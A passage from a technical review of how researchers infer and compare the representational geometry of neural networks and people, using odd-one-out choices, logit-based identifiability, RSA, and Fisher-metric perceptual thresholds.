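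The judge sees two items and a third input, called the probe, and chooses one of the items, each with probability proportional to its similarity to the probe. In the similarity task, the correct choice is the item closer to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is identical to one of the items, and that item is the correct choice.

Let b be the share of all inputs that lie within ε of a typical probe. In the similarity task, exactly one item is in range with probability 2b(1 − b), and the judge then chooses correctly. In all other cases it guesses. In the identification task, the matching item is always in range, and the judge has to guess only if the other item is in range too, which happens with probability b. The chances of a correct answer are therefore

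p_S = 1/2 + b − b² for similarity

p_I = 1 − b/2 for identification

| Share of the space in range | Correct similarity choices | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | .59 | .95 |
| 50% | .75 | .75 |
| 90% | .59 | .55 |

Widening the range up to half the space improves similarity choices but worsens identification, and beyond that point both get worse. If b varies from probe to probe, p_S falls by the variance of b. For example, if b is 10% for half the probes and 90% for the other half, the average is 50% but p_S is only .59. Noise lowers both scores. With Δ = 0.1 and b = 50%, each falls to .70.

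The judge's guesses are the main problem for someone building a map. With a range of 10%, the judge guesses in 82% of similarity trials. Repeating a trial doesn't help if both items are out of range, because the judge will choose each one half the time. These trials contain no information, so the mapmaker has to work out long distances from chains of short ones.

Showing more items at once makes identification harder. At b = 50%, the probability of identifying the right item falls from .75 with two items to .20 with ten. At b = 10%, it is still .65 with ten. The probability of a correct similarity choice at b = 10% falls from .59 with two items to .49 with five, then rises to .54 with ten because a larger set is more likely to include an item in range.

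Nurisso and colleagues first tested the theory on a small network with 50 possible inputs and ten hidden units, whose final step sets negative values to zero (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU). When they trained it to reproduce its inputs, identification improved and similarity choices stayed at chance. When they trained it to choose the nearest of several points on a circle, it developed a limited range by itself, because the ReLU turned the negative similarities of distant points into zeros. Both scores rose at first, but then the range shrank, which further improved identification but made similarity choices worse.

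Within that range, however, similarity declined gradually with distance, and the formulas above matched only roughly. Nurisso and colleagues derived new formulas for a linear decline, which fitted well. At b = 50% they give about .80 for similarity and .85 for identification, both better than the .75 in the table. The trade-off that the paper calls universal holds across input spaces of different shapes, but the numbers depend on how similarity declines within the range.

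The tests on larger networks are less direct. Nurisso and colleagues trained a convolutional network, ResNet-50, on photographs of birds, both to identify species and to judge which of two species was the closer evolutionary relative of a third. Giving more weight to the second task improved performance on it but made identification worse. This is consistent with the theory, but two training goals can compete for many other reasons.

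They also asked three small language models which of two people was born closer to a given year. Accuracy fell as that year moved away from both birth years, which they interpret as a resolution of 70 to 80 years. Two vision-language models (which take images as well as text) also became less accurate beyond a certain distance when asked which of four shapes in the corners of a picture was nearest to a red cross. But a judge with unlimited range could show the same decline if it compared ratios. With birth years of 1550 and 1650, the year 1660 is 110 and 10 years away, a ratio of 11 to 1, whereas 1850 is 300 and 200 years away, a ratio of only 3 to 2. The experiments also measured only answers, so they don't show whether any limit lies in the representation or in the readout.

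### Similar outputs from different representations

Even a complete record of a model's outputs may not fix the distances between its activations. Many classifiers and language models compute the probability of a label y for an input x as

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

where f(x) is the representation at the last layer and g(y) is a vector that the model has learned for the label. In a language model the labels are the words, or pieces of words, that could come next. Suppose two such models give the same probabilities for all inputs and labels, and suppose the vectors f(x) and g(y) each vary in every direction of the space, a condition called diversity. Then the two representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from this known result.

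A linear transformation can change distances a great deal. If three inputs are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second and third are equally far from the first. Tripling the first coordinate of every input and dividing the first coordinate of every label vector by three leaves all the products f(x)·g(y) and all the outputs unchanged. But the second input is now three times as far from the first as the third is. Two models can therefore behave identically but have different activation-derived maps.

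If two models' outputs are only nearly equal, their representations may not even be linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues prove this for outputs that are close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In their construction, two models group inputs into the same clusters, one per class, but arrange the clusters in a different order. As the label vectors get longer, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same class for each input. They still disagree about which class is second most likely, but the probabilities of the wrong classes are so small that they barely affect the divergence. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never rose above 0.001.

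They found something similar in practice when they trained the same network twice on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. The two networks performed almost equally well, yet their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. But their outputs also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the example shows only that equal performance doesn't imply similar representations, which is a weaker point than the theorem's.

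The missing information is in the small probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits, the values f(x)·g(y) from which a model computes its probabilities. They prove that if two models have similar enough logits, their last-layer representations must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees similar logits only if no probability falls below some minimum τ, and even then the guarantee is weak:

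(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With τ = 0.001, a divergence of just 0.001 still allows a squared logit distance of about 190.

In one experiment, "student" networks were trained to imitate a "teacher" on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities by KL divergence reached 48% accuracy, and those that matched its logits reached 49%. However, the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was about 0.52 for the KL students and 0.76 for the logit students. In another experiment, with pictures of birds, the teacher's representations also encoded attributes such as crest colour. A linear classifier could recover these attributes well from the logit students but hardly better than chance from the KL students, although the KL students classified the birds at least as accurately.

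A model's verbal answer usually shows only which response is most likely, not the probabilities that distinguish one arrangement of clusters from another. Asking about many pairs can recover some of this information, because each question focuses on a different comparison.

### Hidden layers with the same function

Layers before the last have even more freedom. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) fully characterises this freedom for networks with two linear layers, where the hidden representation is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. Some of it comes from the stretching described above, since a change in W₁ can be undone in W₂. The hidden layer can also encode properties of the input that the second layer ignores or cancels. For example, a unit that responds to background brightness but has no effect on the output changes the distances between inputs in the hidden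 layer without changing any answers.

A network can solve a task perfectly with almost any dissimilarity matrix in its hidden layer. To demonstrate this, Braun and colleagues chose weights for a task about items in a hierarchy so that the hidden representations of the items formed the outline of an elephant. They also adjusted the weights of a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

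Braun and colleagues had to search for these solutions deliberately, and ordinary training doesn't produce them. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights rules them out. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't, because both depend only on the function that the network computes. An error in W₂ does more damage when the hidden activations are large, and an error in W₁ does more damage when W₂ is large. The most robust solutions therefore keep both the hidden activations and W₂ small, which excludes activity that the task doesn't need. For the most robust solutions, the task and the data determine the dissimilarity matrix uniquely.

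Networks that minimise the size of the weights also have a unique matrix, but in general it is a different one. RSA can therefore give a correlation below 1 between two networks that compute the same function, even if both are of a constrained type. There is no such proof for nonlinear networks. In experiments with digits, adding superfluous units or rescaling existing ones made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights, as the linear theory would suggest.

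### When the inference is safe

A network's answers determine a map of its representations only if the inputs are dense and connected and enough of the comparisons fall within the judge's resolution. The distances on that map then match the network's internal distances, up to a common scale, if the answers come from a fixed threshold or a known link function, or if there are enough rankings.

The map must then correspond to a layer. We can infer the last layer's representation up to a linear transformation if we have the logits for all labels, there are more labels than dimensions, and the diversity condition holds. A question with only two possible answers reveals much less, because the log-odds of "same" and "different" measure the last layer along a single direction. To infer distances from a representation known only up to a linear transformation, we also need a reason to think that the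 network hasn't stretched some directions relative to others, such as training that keeps both activations and weights small. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the linear result to earlier layers of nonlinear networks as an open problem, so for those layers researchers have to measure the agreement between answers and activations directly.

Even without these conditions, if a deterministic model outputs "same" for the pair (x, x) and "different" for (x, y), its activations for the two pairs must differ at every layer that all the information passes through. Identical activations at such a layer would produce identical outputs.

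## Maps built from choices computed on a network's activations

Researchers who can read a network's activations can compute distances directly instead of inferring them from answers. Converting the activations into choices first seems counterproductive, because a choice records only which of three pairs is most similar, not by how much.

Researchers compute choices from a network's activations so that they can compare the network with people. They can't directly observe a person's representation of a lemon, but they can ask the person to pick the odd one out of three pictures. If a formula makes the same kind of choice from the network's activations, researchers can put both sets of choices through the same fitting procedure and compare the two maps property by property. RSA gives only a single number, which was a correlation of 0.55 for the network and the people that Mahner and colleagues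 compared. That could mean that the network captures very well a few of the properties that matter to people, or that it captures all of them roughly.

### Computing the choices

Mahner and colleagues used VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They gave it 24,102 photographs, 13 for each of 1,854 objects, and recorded the activations of the 4,096 units in the penultimate layer, where a ReLU sets negative activations to zero. Of any three photographs, they counted the two whose activations had the largest dot product as belonging together and the third as the odd one out.

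Suppose the layer had only three units, which responded to yellow, round and metallic things:

| | Yellow | Round | Metallic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tennis ball | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Yellow lorry | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The dot product of the lemon and the ball is 2×1 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 4. For the lemon and the lorry it is 8, and for the ball and the lorry it is 4. The rule therefore pairs the lemon with the lorry and picks the tennis ball as the odd one out, although most people would pick the lorry. This happens because the lorry's activations are larger, which raises its dot product with anything that shares a property with it.

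Cosine similarity divides each dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. The three values become 0.80 for the lemon and the ball, 0.63 for the lemon and the lorry, and 0.32 for the ball and the lorry, so the lorry is now the odd one out. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tried both measures on many networks and found that cosine similarity nearly always matched people's choices at least as well as the dot product did.

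For models that cannot answer questions, *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025), a study of emotional responses to videos, states the rule as choosing the item with the greatest average cosine distance from the other two. This always gives the same result as finding the closest pair by cosine and choosing the remaining item. The three pairwise distances have a fixed sum, so an item's total distance from the other two is largest when those two are closest together.

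Mahner and colleagues randomly drew 20 million of the roughly 2.3 trillion triplets that the photographs form. By the d·n·log n rule of thumb, that is enough for about 57 dimensions, somewhat fewer than they found. With a network, one can check whether this shortfall matters by comparing the map with similarities computed directly from the activations. The finished map accounted for 84% of the variance in those similarities.

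### Fitting the dimensions

The fitting procedure gives each image a list of weights x, none of them negative. It models the probability that images i and j are the most similar pair in a triplet as

p = exp(x_i·x_j) / (exp(x_i·x_j) + exp(x_i·x_k) + exp(x_j·x_k))

If the three dot products are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are .67, .24 and .09. People disagree about triplets, so probabilities fitted to their choices partly describe real variation. VGG-16 and the dot-product rule give the same answer to a triplet every time, so a fitted probability of .67 reflects only how imperfectly the map reproduces a fixed choice.

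The procedure starts with 150 dimensions and pulls most weights towards zero, on the assumption that only a few properties are relevant to any one object. It then removes the dimensions that matter for hardly any images. No weight is negative, so one dimension cannot cancel another.

Because weights cannot be negative, the axes also have a meaning that they lack in ordinary multidimensional scaling, where the map can be rotated freely. For example, if two images have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), rotating the map by 45 degrees makes one of the weights negative. A researcher can therefore interpret a dimension by looking for what the images with the largest weights on it have in common.

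Mahner and colleagues repeated the fit 32 times from different random starting points and kept the most reproducible result, which had 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for the people. It means little that these numbers are close, because the number of dimensions depends heavily on the method. In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed the same 4.7 million human choices with a different procedure and needed only 35 dimensions. Their map predicted 63.97% of the choices held back for testing, compared with 64.12% for an older map with 66 dimensions.

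### What the network's dimensions contain

Mahner and colleagues asked 12 people to label each of the network's dimensions from a grid of 30 images, with the highest-weighted images in the top row. The labels covered kinds of object, such as food and technology, and visual properties, such as round, green and stringy. Two experts, who did not know which dimensions came from the network, then rated every dimension as visual, semantic (concerning what the object is or what people know about it), mixed or unclear. They agreed on 82% of the dimensions, and a third rater settled the rest.

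Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while most of the network's were visual or mixed. The experts couldn't interpret 5 of the 68 human dimensions and 6 of the network's 70, but these accounted for 3.8% of the variance in the human map and 8.0% in the network's. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. It was weaker in CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

The raters belonged to the laboratory that ran the study, so an independent check was useful. Mahner and colleagues tried to predict each dimension from vectors of word meanings learned from text alone. As expected, semantic dimensions were easier to predict than visual ones. For the human map, the predictions separated the two kinds with up to 90% accuracy.

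They also tested whether the labels fit the network's dimensions. A linear formula predicted an image's weights on the dimensions from the network's activations, with an R² above 75% for every dimension, so they could estimate the weights of new images too. They mapped which parts of a photograph drove a dimension, generated images to score as high as possible on it, and edited photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black. The results mostly fit the labels.

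But a direct comparison with people revealed problems that these tests had missed. The best-matched pairs of human and network dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but the network's "animal" dimension gave low weights to some animals and high weights to cages and mesh. Its "string" dimension included thin, curved objects that were not string-like. Looking at top-scoring images is a poor way to find such errors, because those images can form a coherent group even when lower-scoring ones do not.

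Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time from the human map and the network's map, and measured how much the probability of the choice changed. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice, but their choices depended on different dimensions.

VGG-16 never performs an odd-one-out task. The researchers compute its choices from dot products of its activations, weighting all 4,096 units equally. Visual properties account for much of the variation in those dot products, but this doesn't show that the activations contain little information about what objects are. The next layer can still use the same activations to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, many of them semantic. People's choices, by contrast, come after whatever reweighting the brain does for the task. Part of the difference between the maps may therefore come from how the choices are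 derived from the representations.

### Doing without the choices

The procedure that found 35 human dimensions doesn't need individual choices. It starts from a similarity matrix S and looks for a table of non-negative weights W such that

S ≈ WWᵀ

The similarity of two images is then the dot product of their rows in W. For people, each entry in S is the share of triplets containing both images in which the two stayed together, with a small correction for pairs that appeared only a few times. For a network, researchers can compute S from the activations without simulating any choices, then fit it the same way as they do for people.

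Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, used this approach on 162 vision networks. They extracted 50 dimensions from each network and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the others. Online participants labelled 1,059 of the 8,100 dimensions. Participants found no clear meaning in 78% of the least widely shared dimensions and 4% of the most widely shared ones. Of the most widely shared dimensions, 80% were semantic or mixed.

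Dimensions found in only one network contributed about as much to that network's similarities as the shared dimensions did. Networks can share a set of semantic dimensions even though much of each network's map is unique to it, so the shared dimensions need not contradict the visual bias in VGG-16.

This study also used a different similarity measure, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the ordinary distance between two activation vectors and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The work on human choices recommends setting σ to 0.4 times the median distance. Two images at the median distance then have a similarity of 0.04, and half of all pairs have less. A map built from these similarities mainly describes which images are close together, like one drawn from the answers of a judge with a short range.

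### Scoring networks against people

Researchers were using odd-one-out choices to compare networks with people before these maps existed. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues counted how often a network's choice matched a person's. Guessing would give 33%, and because people disagree with one another, the best possible score was about 67%. A network's accuracy at classifying photographs hardly predicted its score (a correlation of 0.10). Its architecture also had little effect, but its training objective and training data had a large effect.

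They also found that a linear transformation of the activations, learned from human choices, substantially improved the match, including on two other sets of human judgements. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) went further and retrained the networks themselves on human-like similarities. The retrained networks agreed with people on 66% to 69% of one group of triplets, while people agreed with one another on 62%. On an easier group, the networks reached 93% to 94% and people 89%. The gap that Muttenthaler and colleagues measured is therefore not a fixed limit of such networks.

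A learned transformation has a drawback, which Avitan and Golan (2025) measured with simulated choices in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They fitted 20 networks to the human data, each with its own linear transformation. They then generated choices from one fitted network, with enough randomness to match human disagreement, and refitted all 20 networks from scratch to those choices. The network that produced the choices should have predicted them best.

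Even with 4.2 million triplets, the comparison identified the source network in less than 80% of the simulations, and with 100,000 triplets in less than half. The errors were systematic: one version of CLIP often scored highest when another network was the source. Less flexible transformations made the source easier to identify, but the networks then predicted human choices less well. A high score after fitting is thus weak evidence that a network represents objects as people do, since a network with a different geometry may score as high.

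### A same-different test with a threshold

A same-different rule needs a threshold, unlike an odd-one-out rule, which compares three pairs with one another. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* applies a same-different rule based on cosine distance to 26 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a vector.

Each picture shows two coloured shapes, one on the left and one on the right. Two pictures count as the same if they have the same shapes in the same positions, whatever the colours. In a "different" pair, the shapes have swapped places or a new shape has replaced the one on the left. There are 250 pairs of each kind, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

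The threshold is whichever of 21 candidates, spread over the range of distances, gives the best accuracy on these same 500 pairs. No encoder can score below 50%, because a threshold low enough to call every pair different scores 50%. An encoder whose distances were unrelated to the correct answers would typically score about 52%, because the best of 21 thresholds usually beats 50% by chance.

The table gives six of the results. Isotropy, a common measure of global geometry, is the share of the vectors' variance that lies outside their main direction. In the binding task, the encoder must find which of four pictures has the same arrangement of shapes as a fifth, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

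| Encoder | What it learned to do | Isotropy | Same-different | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | Give altered copies of a picture similar vectors, with little overlap between units | 0.91 | 75.0% | 44.6% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Match the output of another version of itself | 0.94 | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Classify photographs | 0.94 | 64.8% | 15.6% |
| ConvNeXt Base | Classify photographs | 0.22 | 58.6% | 14.6% |
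| MAE ViT-B/16 | Fill in hidden parts of a picture | 0.33 | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Match pictures with captions | 0.91 | 50.0% | 13.8% |

Eleven encoders, including every one trained on captions, scored exactly 50.0%, which is suspiciously low given the help from the threshold. No threshold could help if "same" pairs tended to be farther apart than "different" ones. The published procedure specifies new colours for the second picture only in "same" pairs. If the colours stay the same in "different" pairs, an encoder that is sensitive to colour would place "same" pairs farther apart. Some of the binding scores are also far too low to come from guessing, so those encoders' similarities must be systematically higher for a wrong picture. An encoder that scores 50% may therefore register the arrangement of shapes but give more weight to colour.

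The results count against using global measures to judge what a representation distinguishes. Barlow Twins and the CLIP encoder have the same isotropy, yet they scored 75% and 50%. Across all 26 encoders, isotropy correlated at only 0.11 with binding accuracy, and comparing the encoders' whole geometries by centred kernel alignment was no more informative. A measure of how many independent directions an encoder responds to when its input changes slightly did better, explaining 47% of the variation in binding accuracy. Adding the same-different score raised this to 78%, or 71% when predicting encoders left out of the fit. Distances between well-chosen pairs therefore carry information that is lost in a summary over many photographs. The paper limits its claim to the arrangement of parts and notes that global geometry is still informative for tasks such as classification.

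### Choosing a layer and a distance

For VGG-16, the penultimate layer agreed best with people's odd-one-out choices, and earlier layers had an even stronger visual bias. But the best layer varies with the network and the question. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that class scores often did better than the penultimate layer in networks trained with the standard classification objective, while the penultimate layer often did better in networks trained with other objectives. They also cite studies in which intermediate layers best matched people's judgements of how much a distorted picture differed from the original.

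In language models, the match with people can appear and then fade from layer to layer. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave four models short prompts such as "The description of the color given as #9B081A" (a dark red). At every layer, they computed the cosine distances between the activations for each prompt's last token (piece of text) and compared these distances with human data on colour, pitch, taste and emotion.

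For colour, the match was best in the early to middle layers, where the map resembled the colour wheel, and it weakened towards the output. In one model, Qwen-3-4B, it briefly recovered in the later layers. Musical tones formed an arc in the middle layers, which later layers distorted. The map of emotions stayed comparatively stable after its peak. The map of tastes appeared early and broke down quickly. Someone who looked only at the last layer could conclude that a model has hardly any human-like map of colour, when a clear one exists in earlier layers.

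A poor map in the first layers may only mean that the model hasn't finished decoding the prompt, since it has to decode "#9B081A" before it can represent a colour. In the last layers, the activations are used to predict the next token, for which fine shades of colour matter less. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives this explanation for a similar decline towards the output. It also finds a closer match with human colour space for descriptions with a basic colour term than for those without one.

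The method used to compare maps also affects the result, even with the same layer and cosine distances. Singh and Chopra used both RSA and Procrustes analysis, which rotates one two-dimensional map onto another and measures how well the points coincide. For taste, the Procrustes score was high but the RSA score was low, which they interpret as a good overall arrangement with imprecise individual distances.

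A less favourable explanation is that the Procrustes comparison uses the maps after scaling has discarded whatever didn't fit into two dimensions, and rotation can bring a few points fairly close together by chance. Two unrelated maps of ten points, adjusted to the same overall size, will score about 0.4 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, whereas unrelated matrices have an average RSA correlation of about 0. A Procrustes score for a handful of tastes therefore needs a comparison with shuffled labels before it can count as evidence of a human-like map.

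## Small changes to an input: thresholds and inputs a network cannot tell apart

The maps described so far are of whole photographs, sounds or words, which differ in many ways at once. Researchers can also alter a single input slightly and measure how large the change must be before it can be detected in the activations. This maps the immediate neighbourhood of that input. Two networks can arrange lemons, tennis balls and lorries in the same way and still respond very differently to a slight change in a lemon's colour.

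### Predicting a threshold from the activations

Suppose an input consists of d numbers, such as pixel values, and a layer has n units. The Jacobian J is a table with n rows and d columns that gives the rate at which each unit's activation changes with each pixel. A small change ε to the input moves the activations by approximately Jε. If each unit also has independent Gaussian noise with variance s², the original and the altered input each produce a cloud of possible activations. How easily an observer can tell the clouds apart depends on the distance between their centres relative to the noise:

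detectability = |Jε| / s = √(εᵀFε), where F = JᵀJ / s²

F is the Fisher information metric. If the noise is stronger in some units than in others, or is correlated across units, F becomes JᵀΣ⁻¹J, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise.

Take an input with two pixels and a layer with two units, with s = 1. The first unit's activation rises three times as fast as the first pixel, the second unit's rises exactly as fast as the second pixel, and neither responds to the other pixel:

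```
J = | 3  0 |        F = | 9  0 |
    | 0  1 |            | 0  1 |
```

The sensitivity in a direction is the detectability of a change of length 1, so it is 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. An ideal observer who receives one noisy response to each input picks the altered one correctly in 75% of trials when the detectability is 0.95. The threshold, which is the change needed to reach this detectability, is 0.32 for the first pixel and 0.95 for the second. If both pixels change equally, the sensitivity is √((9 + 1)/2) = 2.24 and the threshold is 0.43. The changes exactly at threshold form an ellipse around the input, three times as long as it is wide.

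Doubling the noise doubles every threshold but doesn't change their ratios. This is convenient because the only noise in a deterministic network is what the experimenter adds. Rotating the activations changes J but not JᵀJ, so this local map, like the distances between activations, doesn't show what each unit does.

Berardino, Laparra and colleagues (2017) point out in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* that these thresholds are the best any observer relying on the layer could achieve. Later layers may discard the difference, and thresholds measured by asking a vision-language model about pairs of pictures reflect any such loss.

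The network has zero sensitivity to some small changes. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) counts the independent directions of such changes as d − r, where d is the number of values in the input and r is the rank of J, the number of independent directions in which the activations can move. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, d is 150,528. The penultimate layer of VGG-16 has 4,096 units, so r is at most 4,096, and at least 146,432 independent directions of small change leave that layer unaffected. Units that a ReLU holds at zero can add to this number because they don't respond to small changes.

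### Choosing which changes to test on people

To test whether people's thresholds follow a network's predictions, researchers have to measure those thresholds, but there are far too many directions to test every one. At 25 trials per direction, one photograph of this size would take almost 3.8 million trials.

Berardino and colleagues tested only the changes that a model predicts to be the most and the least visible, which are the eigenvectors of F with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. In the example above, these are a change to the first pixel alone and a change to the second pixel alone. As *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* recounts, they computed these changes, called eigendistortions, for several models that fitted human ratings of image quality equally well. The eigendistortions still differed greatly between models, and so did how severe people found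 them. The model whose predictions best matched people's judgements imitated the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex.

Two models can make the same predictions about which changes to an image are most and least noticeable but differ on the changes in between. In *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions*, Zhou, Chun and colleagues (2024) therefore choose the changes on which two models' predictions differ most. They estimate that this reduces the measurements from thousands of hours to a single trial for each test image.

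Principal distortions extend the idea to any number of models. For two changes u and v, the method computes the log ratio of each model's sensitivities, log(d(u)/d(v)). It then searches for the u and v that make this number vary most across the models. If model A has sensitivities of 3 and 1, model B of 1 and 3, and model C of 2 and 2, the log ratios are 1.10, −1.10 and 0. Measuring a person's thresholds for just these two changes would show which model comes closest to that person. Using a ratio also removes differences in the overall noise level.

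Principal distortions require fewer changes than eigendistortions, and the difference grows with the number of models. Eigendistortions require two changes per model, or 32 for 16 models. With principal distortions, one could test two changes, discard the worse half of the models, and repeat with two new changes computed for the rest. Getting from 16 models to one would take eight changes.

*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* applies the method to several layers of AlexNet and ResNet50, two older image classifiers. Across 100 photographs, AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast areas, and ResNet50 to changes in areas of nearly uniform colour. The same difference appeared in three separately trained copies of each network. The distortions still separated the networks by architecture when the researchers added versions trained on pictures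 with altered textures, training that makes networks rely more on shape.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small alterations chosen to make it fail, had a much larger effect. When the set included adversarially trained versions, the principal distortions separated the networks by training and no longer by architecture. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to what looks like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth changes in patches of colour or shading around edges.

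The method looks for the largest disagreement, so training on altered textures may still have changed the local map, but by less than the difference between the two architectures. The published pictures also magnify the distortions twentyfold to make them visible, whereas the Fisher metric is only sure to be accurate for vanishingly small changes.

The paper compares models with people only by eye. For each of four models of early vision, it scales the two distortions until the model is equally sensitive to both. If the model is right, the distortions should then look equally strong to people. Both were visible for the simplest and most elaborate models, but for the two models in between, one distortion was obvious and the other invisible. This is evidence against the intermediate models, but it doesn't confirm the other two, because their distortions could both be visible without looking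 equally strong.

Kamao and colleagues measured thresholds with eight participants. They took their directions from three layers of an adversarially trained ResNet50, looking for independent patterns of variation in each layer's responses to 1,000 photographs rather than using the Fisher metric at one image. The alteration became smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. This procedure settles at the size where people answer correctly 70.7% of the time, because they then have a 50% chance of getting two in a row right. Each person completed 1,350 trials, which covered 18 directions at three distances from the centre of gaze.

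At the smallest of these distances, the average threshold was 50.7 for the first layer, 0.51 for a middle layer and 0.17 for a late one. One unit is the standard deviation of a pattern across natural photographs. These figures are hard to compare directly because the patterns account for different shares of each layer's variation. But by four measures of change in the picture itself, people also needed larger changes when the direction came from the first layer.

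Any step along these directions changes the network's activations, so its early layer responds differently to images that look the same to people. Kamao and colleagues found this surprising, because the early layers of such networks were modelled on the early visual cortex. They caution that directions derived from 1,000 pictures may suit the first layer badly if what people notice at an early stage depends strongly on the particular picture.

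### Stretching near category boundaries

Learning to classify changes a network's local map, making two similar inputs easier to tell apart when a category boundary runs between them. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) derive this effect in *Category learning in deep neural networks*. Psychologists call the same effect in people categorical perception.

Their argument starts from the standard measure of error for classifiers, averaged over all possible inputs. To minimise it, a network needs a good readout, and the activations before the readout must carry as much information as possible about the category. In a wide layer with weak noise, this information is greatest when the layer's Fisher metric follows another quantity, the categorical Fisher information, which measures how quickly the probabilities of the categories change with the input. For two categories and a single feature x, with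 P as the probability of the first category, it is

F_cat = (dP/dx)² / (P(1 − P))

If the log-odds of the two categories change steadily with slope k, F_cat simplifies to k²P(1 − P). At the boundary, where P is 0.5, the value is 0.25k². Where P is 0.99, it is 0.0099k², about 25 times smaller. Sensitivity is the square root of the Fisher metric, so if the layer's metric is proportional to F_cat, a change at the boundary can be about five times smaller than one where P is 0.99 and be equally detectable.

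Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal were surprised to find that the peak can lie slightly to one side of the boundary. When one category is more spread out than the other, the slope of the log-odds varies with x. At the boundary, the slope is still increasing in one direction, so the peak lies to that side.

In networks trained on artificial categories and on handwritten digits, the two Fisher metrics matched after learning and were roughly aligned with the boundaries. The theory describes a network that has learned the full distribution of inputs, not one that has memorised a limited set of examples, so how far it holds for a particular layer of a large network has to be measured. Still, a wide gap between two clusters in a map of a classifier's activations may come from the training labels, even if the inputs vary smoothly from one category to the other.

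### What the local map leaves out

The sensitivity at every point doesn't determine which inputs a network can tell apart. Suppose x varies from −1 to 1, and a unit's mean activation is x in one network and |x| in another. Away from zero, both activations change equally fast, so with equal noise the Fisher metrics are identical, and adding up small steps from −0.5 to 0.5 gives the same length for both networks. But the second network gives the same activation for −0.5 and 0.5, while the first gives activations that differ by 1.

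Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information*, use an example of this kind to motivate a metric that includes coarser differences. They blur the input by adding Gaussian noise of variance t, calculate the Fisher metric F_t for the blurred input, average it over the neighbourhood that the blur covers, and add up the results for all amounts of blur:

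G(x) = ∫₀^∞ (φ_t ∗ F_t)(x) dt

Here φ_t is the Gaussian blur and ∗ is the averaging. F_t reflects fine differences when there is little blur, but as the blur increases only coarse differences remain, such as whether x is above or below zero. These coarse differences distinguish the two networks in the example.

Four requirements determine the metric's formula, up to an overall scale. Blurring must shrink distances, the rate of shrinkage must depend only on the responses near x, that rate must not depend on how the responses are written down, and all distances must be zero if the responses carry no information about the input. The average of the metric's trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is exactly twice the mutual information between inputs and responses.

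Azeglio and colleagues tested both metrics on recordings of 50 neurons from each of two monkey visual areas, V1 and V4. They fitted two deep networks with different architectures to each area's recordings. One architecture's predictions correlated with the neurons' responses at 0.75 in V1 and 0.71 in V4, and the other's did similarly well. Under the Fisher metric, the most detectable changes were less similar for two networks fitted to the same area than for two networks of the same architecture fitted to different areas. If the metric described the neurons, networks fitted to the same area should have given similar changes. The changes looked like fine-grained noise and didn't differ clearly between V1 and V4. With the multi-scale metric, the changes were more similar for networks fitted to the same area. The most informative ones were localised edges in V1 and broader patterns in V4.

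They also tried a much simpler model, whose first stage has 12 adjustable parameters. Its Fisher metric picked out sensible, edge-like changes, but the correlation with the neurons' responses fell to 0.20 in V1 and 0.13 in V4.

The failure probably occurs because natural photographs vary in only a few of the possible directions. Neurons' responses to photographs therefore give little information about how they would respond to changes in other directions, and a network fitted to those responses handles such changes in a way that depends on its architecture. This is consistent with the finding that principal distortions separated AlexNet from ResNet50 even across separately trained copies.

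The objection is weaker when the network itself is the object of study, because its Jacobian can be computed exactly and any high sensitivity to fine noise is a property of the network. That sensitivity may still have little to do with how the network organises the inputs it normally receives. The multi-scale metric gives more weight to those inputs, but it depends on which collection of inputs the researcher chooses. It also takes much more computation, because it requires training a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images.

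### Inputs with the same activations

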